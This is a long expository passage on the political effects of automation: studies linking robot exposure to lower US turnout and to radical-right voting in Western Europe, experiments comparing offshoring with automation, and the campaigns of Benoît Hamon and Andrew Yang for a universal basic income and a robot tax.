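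A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because something else might affect both robot adoption and turnout. If a state weakens its unions, for example, employers may have less reason to install labour-saving machines while workers lose touch with politics. Chugunova and colleagues therefore used only the part of American robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, combined with each zone's mix of industries in 1970. The decline of a union in Ohio does not affect whether a Swedish car maker buys robots, so this part should mostly reflect better and cheaper robots. For imports they used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. The method fails if zones with robot-heavy industries were losing voters for some unrelated reason, so they adjusted for each place's earlier voting trend, population, migration, education,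 reliance on manufacturing, and spending on campaign advertising.

Between the early 1990s and 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure reduced the growth of annual household income by \$571 per working-age adult. The same increase in import exposure reduced it by \$762, but this estimate is much less precise, and the two effects are statistically indistinguishable. Imports cut factory employment far more sharply than robots did, while robots also reduced employment outside factories.

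The effects on voting differed more. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in the eight-year growth of votes cast when exposure rises by one standard deviation.

| Election | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| President | −1.0 | +0.6 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| House of Representatives | −1.3 | +1.8 (weak evidence) |

The number of votes grew by about 7.9 per cent over an average eight-year period, so a loss of one point is noticeable but not dramatic. A county with 100,000 voters would have about 1,000 fewer by the end of the period than it otherwise would. The evidence for a difference between robots and imports is stronger for presidential elections than for House elections. When Chugunova and colleagues measured turnout directly, as a share of adult citizens, robots lowered it by about half a point in both kinds of election, but the difference between robots and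 imports was no longer statistically significant in House elections.

They also used the result to estimate a national total. One extra robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about 1 percentage point, or roughly 13 voters for every thousand workers. American employers added about 80,000 robots in an average eight-year period, which at 13 voters per robot means just over a million fewer voters. This total is less certain than the local estimates because the method compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it would miss any effect robots had on turnout everywhere at once.

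Thirteen voters is about twice the six jobs that each robot eliminates, according to an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose method the three researchers borrowed. Some people must therefore have stopped voting without losing a job to a robot. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, people whose background pointed to an occupation that robots could take over were less likely to report having voted in the last presidential election, by about 12 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. They were also more likely to expect to lose their jobs within a year. Living in a robot-exposed area made no further difference to voting. Some people in vulnerable occupations may stop voting while they still have work.

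Chugunova and colleagues predicted each person's occupation from age, sex, schooling, region and father's job, because automation may already have led some people to change occupation. The predicted automation risk is therefore partly a measure of class background, and the children of manual workers may vote less for reasons unrelated to robots. Controls for schooling and income reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

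### Whether voters think government can help

Chugunova and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021 to find out why robots and imports affected turnout differently. Each participant read a mock newspaper article about factory layoffs caused by new labour-saving technology, foreign competition (particularly from China) or a reorganisation. Participants thought the layoffs equally damaging whatever the cause, but they disagreed about who could have stopped them.

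| Answer | Automation | Trade | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |

Readers of the automation story also agreed most strongly that politicians paid the problem too little attention, averaging 5.36 on a seven-point scale, against 5.06 for readers of the trade story. They evidently thought automation mattered but had little hope that anyone in Washington could stop it.

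Chugunova and colleagues connect this to turnout through a standard model of the decision to vote:

$$U = P \cdot B + D - c$$

Here $B$ is how much better off the voter would be if the preferred candidate won, $P$ is the chance that one vote decides the election, $D$ is the satisfaction of voting itself, and $c$ is the time and trouble it takes to vote. If no government can stop the robots, $B$ is small for a worker who cares mainly about them, so she has less reason to vote. Someone angry about imports can hope for tariffs, which raises $B$, and may enjoy supporting a party that shares the anger, which raises $D$.

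The researchers drop $P$ from the model because it is negligible in a national election. But if $P$ is negligible, then so is $P$ times $B$, and what government can do should hardly matter to anyone's decision whether to vote. Their explanation works only if people vote as if their vote counted, or if hope is part of the satisfaction of voting. Many people may well think this way, but the experiment could not test it because it measured opinions about layoffs, not turnout.

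The experiment's timing raises another doubt. By 2021 Americans had heard Trump promise for years that tariffs would bring jobs back, but no comparable politician had told them what government could do about machines. Hearing so little about remedies may have led Americans to believe that automation is inevitable, even if that belief also discouraged politicians from proposing any. In the 1960s, when Kennedy and the unions were offering remedies, many people apparently expected government to act.

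Presidential campaigns also advertised less in areas more exposed to robots. Chugunova and colleagues examined television advertising in the 2008 and 2016 elections, using a Wesleyan Media Project database that covers all 210 American media markets. For each additional standard deviation of robot exposure, presidential campaigns spent \$1.31 less per household and probably ran about 1,100 fewer advertisements. Yet they ran about 89 more that linked jobs to China or trade, while apparently spending less on advertisements about jobs in general and about Social Security. Exposure to Chinese imports made no clear difference to any of these figures. House campaigns showed few clear differences, apart from running fewer advertisements about Social Security in robot-exposed areas. The database has no category for automation, so it can't show whether any candidate mentioned it.

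The researchers suggest that campaigns may have expected fewer people to vote in these areas and spent their money elsewhere. The neglect could also have discouraged people from voting, although the turnout estimates already account for advertising spending. Either way, a loop could form in which workers who fear imports keep voting and politicians offer them tariffs, but the tariffs give firms that can no longer buy cheap parts abroad a stronger reason to install machines. Something similar happened on a small scale at Carrier's Indianapolis plant, where automation followed a promise to keep production at home.

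### The foreign beneficiary

Baccini and colleagues attribute the contrast to who gains the jobs. When a company moves a factory to Mexico, Mexican workers get the jobs, and people who see the world as a contest between groups can see a rival group winning. Robots belong to no rival group. They expected the reaction to offshoring to be strongest among white Americans, whom they describe as a historically dominant group, many of whose members feel they are losing ground.

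Their main evidence is an experiment with 3,505 American adults in the winter of 2021–22. Participants read that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt, with the reason assigned at random. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how well different kinds of leader would prevent such layoffs. Baccini and colleagues were most interested in three kinds: a politician who accepts that force is sometimes necessary, one who does not feel bound by the rules, and one who helps local people even if it upsets others in the country.

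People who read about bankruptcy gave these leaders an average of 5.0. Reading about offshoring instead raised the average by about 0.21 points, while reading about automation raised it by only 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. If the two causes really had the same effect, a gap this large would turn up about three times in a hundred. Reading about offshoring didn't increase support for political outsiders or for leaders who listen to the people, perhaps because most participants liked a leader who listens whichever story they read. The gap between offshoring and automation is probably real but small, and a fifth of a point on this scale won't decide an election by itself.

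The racial part of the explanation is less secure. Baccini and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers were non-white. White participants guessed about 56 fewer than non-white participants for offshoring and about 50 fewer for automation. If fear for one's own group were specific to offshoring, the gap for automation should have been much smaller. People who thought offshoring mainly hit white workers reacted to it more strongly, and the equivalent link for automation was weaker. But the margins of error around the two estimates overlap widely, and the study did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the people who held them may explain their reaction.

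The researchers found a similar pattern in the American National Election Studies from 1996 to 2016, which they matched with layoffs in up to 597 counties. White workers whose jobs could be sent abroad were more likely to call politicians crooked or uncaring where layoffs were high. White workers in routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate, became less likely to do so as layoffs rose. Among non-white workers in both kinds of job, more layoffs were associated with less distrust. The layoff records don't include causes, so the researchers had to assume that workers in offshorable jobs would attribute local layoffs to offshoring, even though automation may have caused some of them.

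Even the experiment can't isolate the effect of foreigners gaining the jobs, because offshoring differs from automation in other ways. Offshoring looks more like a choice, seems easier for a president to punish, and takes away a whole plant. *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* lists these rival explanations but doesn't test them against its own. A cleaner test would describe a company moving its factory to another American state, so that the jobs go to other Americans.

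### Visibility, progress and misplaced blame

Offshoring may get more attention because it is easier to see. A factory closes on a known date, and reporters can film the empty building. Robots often take over one task at a time, and a firm can shrink its workforce by not replacing retirees. This probably helps explain why reporters and candidates found the Carrier story so useful. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because participants in both experiments always read about a mass layoff and still reacted differently depending on its cause. Automation has also been visible before, as in the engine plants that Kennedy described.

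Another possible explanation is that people associate technology with progress. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) note that a better safety net would help manufacturing workers whether machines or foreign competition threatened their jobs, yet voters and officials keep arguing about which is to blame. Their explanation, as Baccini and colleagues summarise it, is based on comparative advantage, the idea that countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively cheaply. Rich countries are good at producing with a lot of machinery, so automation uses that strength, whereas offshoring reminds people that their labour is expensive. Most Americans also enjoy the benefits of technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9 per cent thought more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing.

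*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested several of these ideas on 2,977 people chosen to match the American population. Everyone read about a food manufacturer cutting a fifth of its workforce. Some learned that machines would replace the workers, and the rest got no explanation. Those told about the machines were no more supportive of retraining, benefits, company taxes or regulation. They did not think automation especially unfair, and they were more likely to call the firm justified. They worried more about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

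The lack of personal fear seems to matter most, since a voter who expects robots to take other people's jobs has little reason to change her vote. The null result on policy is less surprising given that close to 75 per cent of the people who read the version that gave no cause for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help, which left automation limited room to raise support. *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, a journal article about the experiment, which compared layoffs caused by offshoring, automation and bankruptcy, shows that people gave politicians more responsibility for preventing automation layoffs than for preventing bankruptcies. People apparently want help for workers who lose their jobs to machines, though not much more than they want it for anyone else who loses a job.

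Nicole Wu offers a different explanation in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023). She argues that Americans like technology even though they fear for jobs, so workers threatened by machines seek protection in policies against foreigners rather than machines. Data from the 2016 election survey fit this explanation. Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after allowing for education, income, party and nationalism. The same pattern held among workers in jobs that imports hardly affect, such as teachers and restaurant servers. Because these workers had little to fear from foreign factories, their opposition to trade is harder to explain as self-interest.

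Ladreit's experiment adds some support. Participants who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition favoured tariffs and immigration limits more than others did, but only when the article gave no reason for the layoffs. The difference disappeared when the article named automation as the cause. A candidate who correctly blamed automation for layoffs might therefore reduce such workers' support for tariffs. But by Ladreit's account, Wu's own experiment found that mentioning automation had no average effect on support for trade or immigration limits, though supporters of different parties reacted differently.

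Many workers also recognize that technology cost them their jobs. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35 per cent gave replacement by technology as a reason they were not working, against 32 per cent who gave jobs going overseas. Misplaced blame is also hard to reconcile with the turnout figures. If workers in robot-exposed areas generally blamed China, they should have voted at about the same rate as workers in import-exposed areas, but they voted less. Perhaps some blamed foreigners and kept voting while others blamed machines and stayed home, but no survey seems to have followed the same people closely enough to check.

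Employers' interests may also help explain why trade became a bigger electoral issue than automation. Research that Chugunova and colleagues cite shows that members of Congress voted for more protectionist bills when Chinese imports hit their districts harder. A factory owner facing Chinese competition wants tariffs as much as the workforce does, and can lobby for them. An owner who buys robots wants the opposite of what the displaced workers want. Politicians who listen mainly to business would therefore hear calls for protection against imports but not against robots. This explanation doesn't assume that voters are confused or prejudiced. It fits Carrier less well, because Trump campaigned on the company's planned move even though management wanted to leave and only the workers wanted it to stay.

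### Did robots decide the 2016 election?

Automation may still have influenced votes in 2016 without anyone campaigning on it. Frey and colleagues compared 3,108 counties and found that Trump gained more over Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, where robot exposure had risen faster between 2011 and 2015. Before they adjusted for other differences, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the Republican share of the two-party vote. When they adjusted for demography, industry, trade and offshoring, and compared only counties in the same state, the gain was 0.5 points. They then used each zone's mix of industries in 1980 to remove recent local influences, much as Chugunova and colleagues did with European robots, and the estimate rose to 1.3 points.

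They used that last figure to calculate what would have happened with less automation. If robot exposure had grown 10 per cent less, Clinton would have won Michigan, and if it had grown 75 per cent less, she would also have won Wisconsin. If it had grown 95 per cent less, she would have won Pennsylvania too, and with it the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260.

This result is fragile. Pennsylvania changes hands by only 0.01 percentage points in the calculation, so an effect even slightly smaller than 1.3 would leave the state, and the presidency, with Trump. With the estimate of 0.5 instead, only Michigan flips and Trump wins by 290 to 248. Frey and colleagues also tried predicting exposure from robot adoption in ten European countries. With all their controls in place, that method gave an estimate of 6.8, with a margin of error so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. Many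 things could have tipped an election this close. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, so robots could have been decisive there without being a major cause of his support.

The Republican share can also rise without anyone switching to Trump. In a county with 500 voters for each party, it rises from 50 to 51 per cent if 20 Democrats stay home. This would reconcile the higher Republican share with the lower turnout that Chugunova and colleagues found, but their data do not show which party lost the missing voters. Studies of Western Europe also link automation to voting for the radical right, in party systems where discontented voters have more parties to choose from.

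In all the research on actual votes, the effects of robots are hard to separate from those of foreign competition. Both hit places that depend on factories. In 1990, manufacturing provided 24.5 per cent of jobs in the quarter of commuting zones most exposed to robots and 25.4 per cent in the quarter most exposed to Chinese imports, against 16.9 per cent in the average zone. Technology also makes offshoring easier, because a machine that simplifies a task lets a less skilled worker abroad do it. But automation can discourage offshoring by making low foreign wages less attractive. Many firms treat automation and offshoring as alternative ways to cut the same costs.

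Baccini and colleagues think this makes it difficult for studies of real votes to separate the effects. Frey and colleagues are more confident, because robot use varies widely between manufacturing industries and overlaps only partly with import competition. They have a point, since car plants bought many robots and furniture makers lost out mostly to China. But their measure of Chinese imports stops in 2011, just when their measure of robots begins, so it could miss a factory that lost out to foreign competition during Obama's second term. It also leaves out jobs that companies moved to Mexico, which Perot and Trump complained about most memorably.

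Experiments avoid the problem by telling people why the layoffs happened, but real workers often can't be sure. Someone who lost a job at Carrier's Indianapolis plant after 2016 could reasonably have blamed either the move to Mexico or the new machines, since the company had announced both within a year.

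## Robots and radical-right voting in Western Europe

In much of western Europe, workers who have given up on the main parties can vote for a radical-right party, such as the National Front in France or the League in Italy. These parties campaign mainly on immigration, national identity and hostility to the European Union. They seldom talk about machines, though Marine Le Pen, the National Front's leader, conceded in a 2017 interview that people had good reason to fear robots. Yet people whose work robots can do have been more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Losing work to machines therefore seems to have shifted votes in countries where hardly anyone campaigned on the issue, apart from a French campaign for a robot tax in 2017.

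### Who would have had the factory jobs

A test that rates each voter's current occupation by how easily a machine could do it misses many of those who have already lost out to automation. A man who loses his job in a car plant to a robot and becomes a cleaner would count as safe, because cleaning is hard to automate. So would a school-leaver who took a job in a bar because the plant had stopped hiring.

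Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, got round this by estimating which job each person would probably have had before the robots came. An earlier version of the work, *We Were the Robots* (2019), gives the formula:

$$E_{i} = \Delta R \,\sum_j \Pr(o_i = j \mid \text{age, gender, education, region})\;\theta_j$$

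Here $\Delta R$ is the percentage growth in the country's stock of industrial robots over the two years before an election. The probability is the chance that someone of the same age, gender and education in the same region worked in occupation $j$ in the early 1990s. $\theta_j$ is a score for how easily machines could take over that occupation. It is low for jobs that need originality, social skill or nimble fingers in awkward spaces.

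In a hypothetical region with two occupations, assembly work has a score of 0.9 and care work a score of 0.3. A man who left school at 16 had a 60 per cent chance of doing assembly work in 1992, and a woman with a degree had a 5 per cent chance. His vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.66, and hers is 0.33. If the country's robot stock then grows by 20 per cent before an election, his exposure is 0.13 and hers is 0.07. If the stock doesn't grow, both are zero. Like Chugunova and colleagues in their American study, the three researchers predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries.

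The measure relies on age, gender, schooling and region, which predict a person's occupation only roughly and together mostly pick out less educated people, especially men, in industrial regions. The 2019 version did not adjust separately for age, gender and education because they were already part of the measure. Anything else that drew such men towards the radical right in the years when robots spread fastest would therefore look like an effect of robots.

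### How many votes

Anelli and colleagues applied the measure to surveys of voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, since average support in the sample was only around 5 per cent. The gap between the most and least exposed people was more than 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002, where exposure was more uneven. The article, as quoted in Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, reports an increase of 2.8 points on a baseline of 4.8 per cent, presumably for a smaller step in exposure.

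Exposure also raised support for the radical left, but only by about a third as much as for the radical right. The 2019 version, which covered 14 countries and used district election results as well as surveys, found no gain for left parties and, if anything, losses for the mainstream left. The effect on the radical right is the more dependable finding because it appears in both versions.

The link between exposure to robots and radical-right voting remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. But if robots make people more hostile to immigrants, controlling for that hostility removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Piero Stanig, one of the three, thinks robots do increase this hostility. He told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right,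 study finds*, that exposed workers tended to be more nativist and more disenchanted with democracy. He also warned against treating economic distress as the only or main cause of radical-right success.

Factories do not install robots fast enough to explain how quickly radical-right parties have grown in recent elections. Germany's AfD won 10.4 per cent of the vote in 2021 and 20.8 per cent in 2025, and Austria's Freedom Party rose from about 16 per cent in 2019 to almost 29 per cent in 2024, according to figures in *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*. It is also unclear whether an effect estimated when these parties averaged 5 per cent would be the same size now.

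### Fearing decline and losing the job

Robots and computers have mainly replaced routine work, meaning repetitive tasks that follow fixed rules, such as those of clerks and machine operators. But most routine workers have kept their jobs, as Im points out in his dissertation, *Status Decline and Welfare Competition Worries from an Automating World of Work* (2021). Their occupations have shrunk mainly because employers hire fewer new workers. Far more voters therefore work in a declining occupation than have lost a job to a machine, and the two groups behave differently.

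One part of the dissertation, a 2019 article with three colleagues, compares voters in 11 countries by the share of workers in their occupation whose jobs machines could largely do. As that share rises from zero to 60 per cent, the probability of voting for the radical right rises by about 4 points and the probability of voting for a major centre-right party falls by 16. Support for the two kinds of left party in the analysis hardly changes. The only other option was not voting, which probably accounts for most of the rest of the centre right's loss.

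The link between automation risk and radical-right voting varied with how people were managing financially. The survey asked whether they were living comfortably on their income, coping, finding it difficult or finding it very difficult. Automation risk was associated with more radical-right voting among those who were comfortable and, most clearly, among those who were just coping. There was no such link among people in real difficulty. The article also cites the 2012 French presidential election, in which 35 per cent of socially secure blue-collar workers voted for Le Pen, against 20 per cent of insecure ones. However, even among threatened workers who were managing, Im could not show that they were more likely to vote for the radical right than to abstain.

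These comparisons involve different people at one moment, so they cannot show how someone's vote changes when they go from fearing the loss of a job to losing it. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) used surveys that followed the same people over many years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Routine workers who kept their jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who lost or left routine jobs leaned towards left-wing parties, but they were also between 6 and 15 per cent more likely to abstain, according to Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right*. In an earlier version of the study, Kurer found that support for right-wing populists faded as soon as people left routine work, whether their situation improved or worsened. That makes it less likely that routine jobs simply attract people who already favour these parties.

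Kurer's results also help reconcile the European evidence with the American finding that robots lower turnout. The same pressure on jobs can lead people who still have their jobs to cast protest votes and people who have lost them to abstain. The balance between protest voting and abstention probably depends on whether a protest party is on the ballot, but few studies have examined both outcomes together.

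### Fear for oneself and fear for society

The people whose occupations put them at risk from automation may not be the ones who feel at risk. In survey data from voters in 15 European countries, people who thought machines threatened their own jobs were more likely than others to vote for left parties and less likely to vote for the populist right. People who worried about automation's effect on workers in general were more likely to vote for the populist right. The link between personal fear and left voting is less certain, because in countries with a populist-right party but no populist-left one, it depends on whether the analysis accounts for voters' general left-right position.

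This may be consistent with Kurer, whose radical-right voters were people in threatened jobs. A machine operator with 20 years' service may rightly expect to keep his job until he retires, while he watches his trade disappear around him. He would report little fear for himself but a good deal for people like him. By contrast, someone who expects to lose his job has reason to want better unemployment benefits, which left parties traditionally offer. No study has yet tracked both kinds of fear in the same workers over time to check this.

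Graduates fit this pattern less well. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used the OECD's Risks that Matter survey, which asked people in 27 member countries in October and November 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to a robot, software, an algorithm or AI within five years. About a third thought it likely, and graduates were almost as worried as everyone else. Graduates who felt threatened were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a populist or radical-right party. Their support for left parties was about 2 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, feeling threatened made no clear difference to support for the populist right.

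This is the most relevant evidence available on white-collar work, but the effect is small. If a third of graduates feel threatened and each is 3 percentage points more likely to back these parties, the fear adds only about one point to the parties' support among all graduates. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because supporters of populist parties may already be more pessimistic about the future. Knotz classified the US Republicans as populist and the British Conservatives as not populist, but changing either classification made little difference to the result. The interviews ended just before ChatGPT was released, so they provide no evidence of how office workers vote after seeing a machine write their reports.

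The results on personal fear still point in opposite directions for Knotz's graduates and for voters in the 15 countries. This may be partly because Knotz's main question was only about the respondent's own job. People who fear for their own jobs often worry about everyone else's too, so his estimate may include some of the effect of that wider worry.

### From lost status to nationalism

Kurer argues that the threat from machines benefits radical-right parties, which talk about foreigners, because it endangers workers' status. When employers want fewer clerks and machine operators, these jobs lose standing, even for people who still hold them. People who feel their status slipping tend to draw a sharper line between themselves and groups they regard as lower, such as immigrants and the unemployed. Radical-right parties promise to restore an older order in which a steady job and a traditional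 way of life earned respect. *Who Is Left Behind* supports this account with its broader finding that falling behind other people matters more than worsening finances in itself, although that finding does not concern machines in particular.

Im's results on unemployment benefits are also consistent with it. Workers at higher risk of automation were more willing to cut the benefits of unemployed people who turned down jobs beneath their qualifications, although self-interest should make them favour leniency, since they may soon be unemployed themselves. Support for cuts rose by about 21 points between the lowest and highest automation risk. When the refused job offered lower pay, the pattern depended on the economy. High-risk workers were much tougher than low-risk ones in Spain and Italy, where unemployment had risen over the previous decade, and more lenient in Germany and Poland, where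 it had fallen. Im suggests that in hard times high-risk workers see the unemployed as rivals for scarce money and also want to distance themselves from them, but he did not measure either feeling directly.

The most direct evidence that automation can turn people against immigrants comes from an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, cited by Anelli and colleagues. Participants had to propose layoffs at an imaginary company, and they chose more immigrant workers when the reason was labour-saving automation than when it was restructuring. These choices may not predict how people vote, however. Knotz found that changes in views on social policy explained little of the shift among graduates. He suspects that authoritarian attitudes explain more, but the OECD survey had no questions that would let him test this.

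Exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and may have wanted to vote for whoever was furthest from power. This explanation is simpler than those based on status or immigrants, but it doesn't explain why the radical left gained much less than the radical right. *We Were the Robots* suggests that promises of redistribution lost credibility as public money grew tight and the main parties' welfare policies converged. Trade unions, which used to connect factory workers with left parties, have also weakened, partly because of robots. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) found that in 15 countries between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell more in regions with more exposure to robots, because employment moved to industries where fewer workers belonged to unions. A study would still have to show that workers without a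 union go on to vote for the radical right.

According to a review of the research by Gallego and Kurer (2022), *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, the political scientist Jane Gingrich found that routine workers were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with generous early retirement, public services or job protection. This suggests that loss of income is not their main motive. She found that they were also more likely than other workers to vote for the mainstream left, so the radical right is not alone in attracting them.

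### Whether voters have machines in mind

The European surveys used by Anelli, Im and their colleagues record people's votes and occupations but not what they blamed for their troubles, so this evidence does not show that anyone chose a party because of robots. Im and his co-authors had to assume that workers somehow sense the automation risk of their occupation.

Workers exposed to robots may not see them as a threat to their jobs. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norwegian workers, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure made workers only 2.6 per cent more likely to say they feared replacement by a machine. Gallego and Kurer think voters often blame trade and immigration for losses that technology caused, partly because politicians have more to gain from blaming foreigners. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since Western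 European workers have often faced foreign competition and new machines at the same time.

In the spatial model, automation can shift votes even if voters give no weight to parties' positions on it. A clerk whose occupation is shrinking may come to care more about immigration, or to want less of it, and the party closest to her on that issue then gains. If asked to name the country's most important problem, she would say immigration and probably mean it. No party has to mention robots for this to happen, and a party that offered her a robot tax might not win her back, because she would be judging it on immigration.

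### The people who gain

Many workers have gained from computers, and most have not lost out. Gallego and Kurer describe the winners as a larger but less conspicuous group than the losers. With a colleague, they followed British workers over time and found that investment in computers and software brought many of them modest but steady pay rises. These workers became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when it was the Conservatives. German regions that adopted more robots or invested more in information technology lost factory and routine jobs but gained even more jobs in services and skilled office work. People in those occupations tend to hold progressive views, so the change may have helped Green and other new left parties more than the radical right.

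People who gained from robots also make it harder to estimate the effect on those who lost. In their 2019 version, Anelli and colleagues compared more and less exposed people within the same country and election, which measures the gap between them but not the total effect of robots on the election result. A gap of 3.5 points could mean that exposed voters moved 3.5 points towards the radical right and nobody else moved, or that they moved 2 points towards it while people who gained from robots moved 1.5 points away. In the second case, robots would have made the electorate more divided while barely changing the radical right's share of the vote.

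## Two candidates who ran on automation: Hamon in 2017 and Yang in 2020

Benoît Hamon told French voters in 2017 that machines were taking their work and that the state should respond with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, with or without a job. The radical right seldom made this argument. Hamon won the Socialist Party's presidential nomination that January, then took 6.4 per cent of the vote in the first round of the election in April. Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur who had never held public office, ran for the 2020 Democratic nomination with a similar warning and the same proposal, and dropped out after winning 2.8 per cent in the New Hampshire primary. The Triple Revolution had proposed something close to a universal basic income in 1964.

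Voters who backed either man because of automation had to believe both that machines would eliminate a great many jobs and that cash payments were the right response. Hamon's main opponent attacked the payments, while Yang's best-known opponent denied that machines were the main problem.

### Hamon's income and his robot tax

Hamon was education minister until 2014, when he left the government after opposing President François Hollande's economic policy. He then became a leading critic of Hollande within the Socialist Party. He expected the digital revolution "to make work increasingly rare", as the news agency AFP reported in *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future* (2017). He told the newspaper Le Monde that Western economies were already starting to lose hundreds of thousands of low-skilled jobs. The French labour force alone was 28 million, so his case for paying everybody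 an income rested on losses still to come. Estimates of those losses in the French debate ranged from about 10 per cent of jobs to about 40 per cent, according to the online review La Vie des idées (2017).

Hamon planned to introduce a universal basic income in stages. The state would first raise the main means-tested benefit to €600 a month and pay it automatically, because about a third of the people entitled to it never claimed. Everyone aged 18 to 25 would get the same €600 whatever their income. Later the payment would go to all adults and rise to €750. He also wanted to tax robots, and to shorten the working week so that the remaining jobs could be shared out.

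One of the two versions of the robot tax appeared on Hamon's campaign website, which Vice's *A French presidential candidate wants to tax robots to save human workers* translated. It would have charged social contributions on all the value a company adds, not just on its wages. Suppose a factory adds €10 million of value a year, pays €6 million of that in wages, and owes contributions of 40 per cent on the wages, or €2.4 million. If the owner buys robots and halves the wage bill, the contributions drop to €1.2 million even though output is unchanged. A charge of 24 per cent on all value added would raise €2.4 million in both cases. This has the advantage that nobody would have to decide what counts as a robot, but the charge would also fall on any business with expensive equipment and few employees, even one that had never dismissed anybody.

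Hamon's final manifesto described a special contribution on robots. The money would go into a fund to retrain workers and create as many jobs as disappeared, and companies whose workforce grew as they automated would pay nothing. This exemption probably would have let off many of the companies responsible for the job losses. Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues later found that French manufacturers that bought robots took on workers, while their competitors cut jobs. Under Hamon's plan, the robot buyers would have been exempt because they were hiring, and the shrinking competitors would have had no robots to tax.

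### The Socialist primary

Hamon led the first round of the primary on 22 January with 36.5 per cent, ahead of Manuel Valls, Hollande's former prime minister, with 31.9 per cent. Their televised debate three days later was the closest France came to an argument about the future of work. Valls said he was for "a society of work" and called the universal income a message of discouragement and abdication. He accepted that machines would destroy some jobs but expected others to appear. He also called himself the "candidate for your payslip" and Hamon the candidate for the tax form, according to Naharnet's *Hamon Pitches Fresh Ideas to French Socialists*.

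The cost of Hamon's plan was easy to attack because anyone could work it out. Paying each of France's 51.6 million adults €750 a month, or €9,000 a year, would take €464 billion a year, about 21 per cent of national income. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, subtracted what the state might save on existing benefits and recover from tax breaks and tax evasion, and estimated a net cost of between €305 billion and €424 billion a year. Hamon said the plan would cost €300 billion, while the French Economic Observatory (OFCE), a research institute at Sciences Po university, said €480 billion.

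Valls had shown interest in a basic income himself, and he countered with a "decent income" of €800 a month for the poorest only. Even so, the cost argument worked. Milner (2017), in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, wrote that Valls had steered attention away from the wider questions about work, and that reporters took up the technical question of how to fund the payment. In a Harris poll of 1,000 French workers that week, only 38 per cent favoured the proposal. The satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo announced on its front page that the work-shy had found their candidate.

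Hamon nevertheless won the run-off on 29 January by 58.7 per cent to 41.3. Revue Politique, a French political journal, attributes this victory largely to his universal income proposal. Milner, writing before the run-off, thought his first-round lead was mostly "a victory by default", a protest against Hollande's record by voters who associated Valls with it.

The polling slightly favours Milner's view but doesn't settle the question. Harris (2017) found that 41 per cent of first-round voters thought Hamon had run the best campaign, about twice as many as named Valls. His ideas clearly helped him to stand out. But he also had the endorsement of Arnaud Montebourg, another critic of Hollande. Montebourg had come third with about 17.5 per cent, and his programme did not include a universal income. Together the two men had won 54 per cent, so an anti-Hollande candidate with no interest in robots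 would have had a good chance against Valls.

The electorate was also small. About 1.6 million people voted in the first round, roughly a million fewer than in the Socialist primary of 2011, and only 37 per cent of those who voted told Harris that they felt close to the party. The 1.18 million who chose Hamon in the run-off were 2.5 per cent of registered voters.

### Friendly economists and a smaller income

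Hamon's best-known academic supporters did not fully share his premise. On the day of the debate, the economist Thomas Piketty, the sociologist Dominique Méda and other researchers published a letter in Le Monde defending his basic income proposal as credible and bold. According to *France*, a collection of reports for a network of basic-income supporters (Coelho, 2018), the letter described a payment limited to people on low wages, which was not what Hamon was then proposing. Piketty wanted the money to appear on payslips as a supplement to wages, and expected automation to change working life less than others did. In a collection of essays published by OFCE (2017), several economists also doubted that work was becoming scarce. One contributor, the liberal philosopher Gaspard Koenig, favoured a basic income because he found the existing benefit paternalistic. He wanted it to take the form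 of a €500 tax credit alongside a single 25 per cent income tax.

Supporters could therefore agree on a payment without agreeing that machines made it necessary. This broadened the coalition for basic income but did not strengthen Hamon's claim that his party was the one with an answer to automation.

On 9 March, on the television programme L'Émission politique, Hamon moved most of the way to the economists' version. The first stage would now go only to people earning less than 1.9 times the minimum wage, and the 18-to-25s would face the same means test as everyone else. The payment would fall by 28 cents for each euro earned:

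$$P = 600 - 0.28\,w$$

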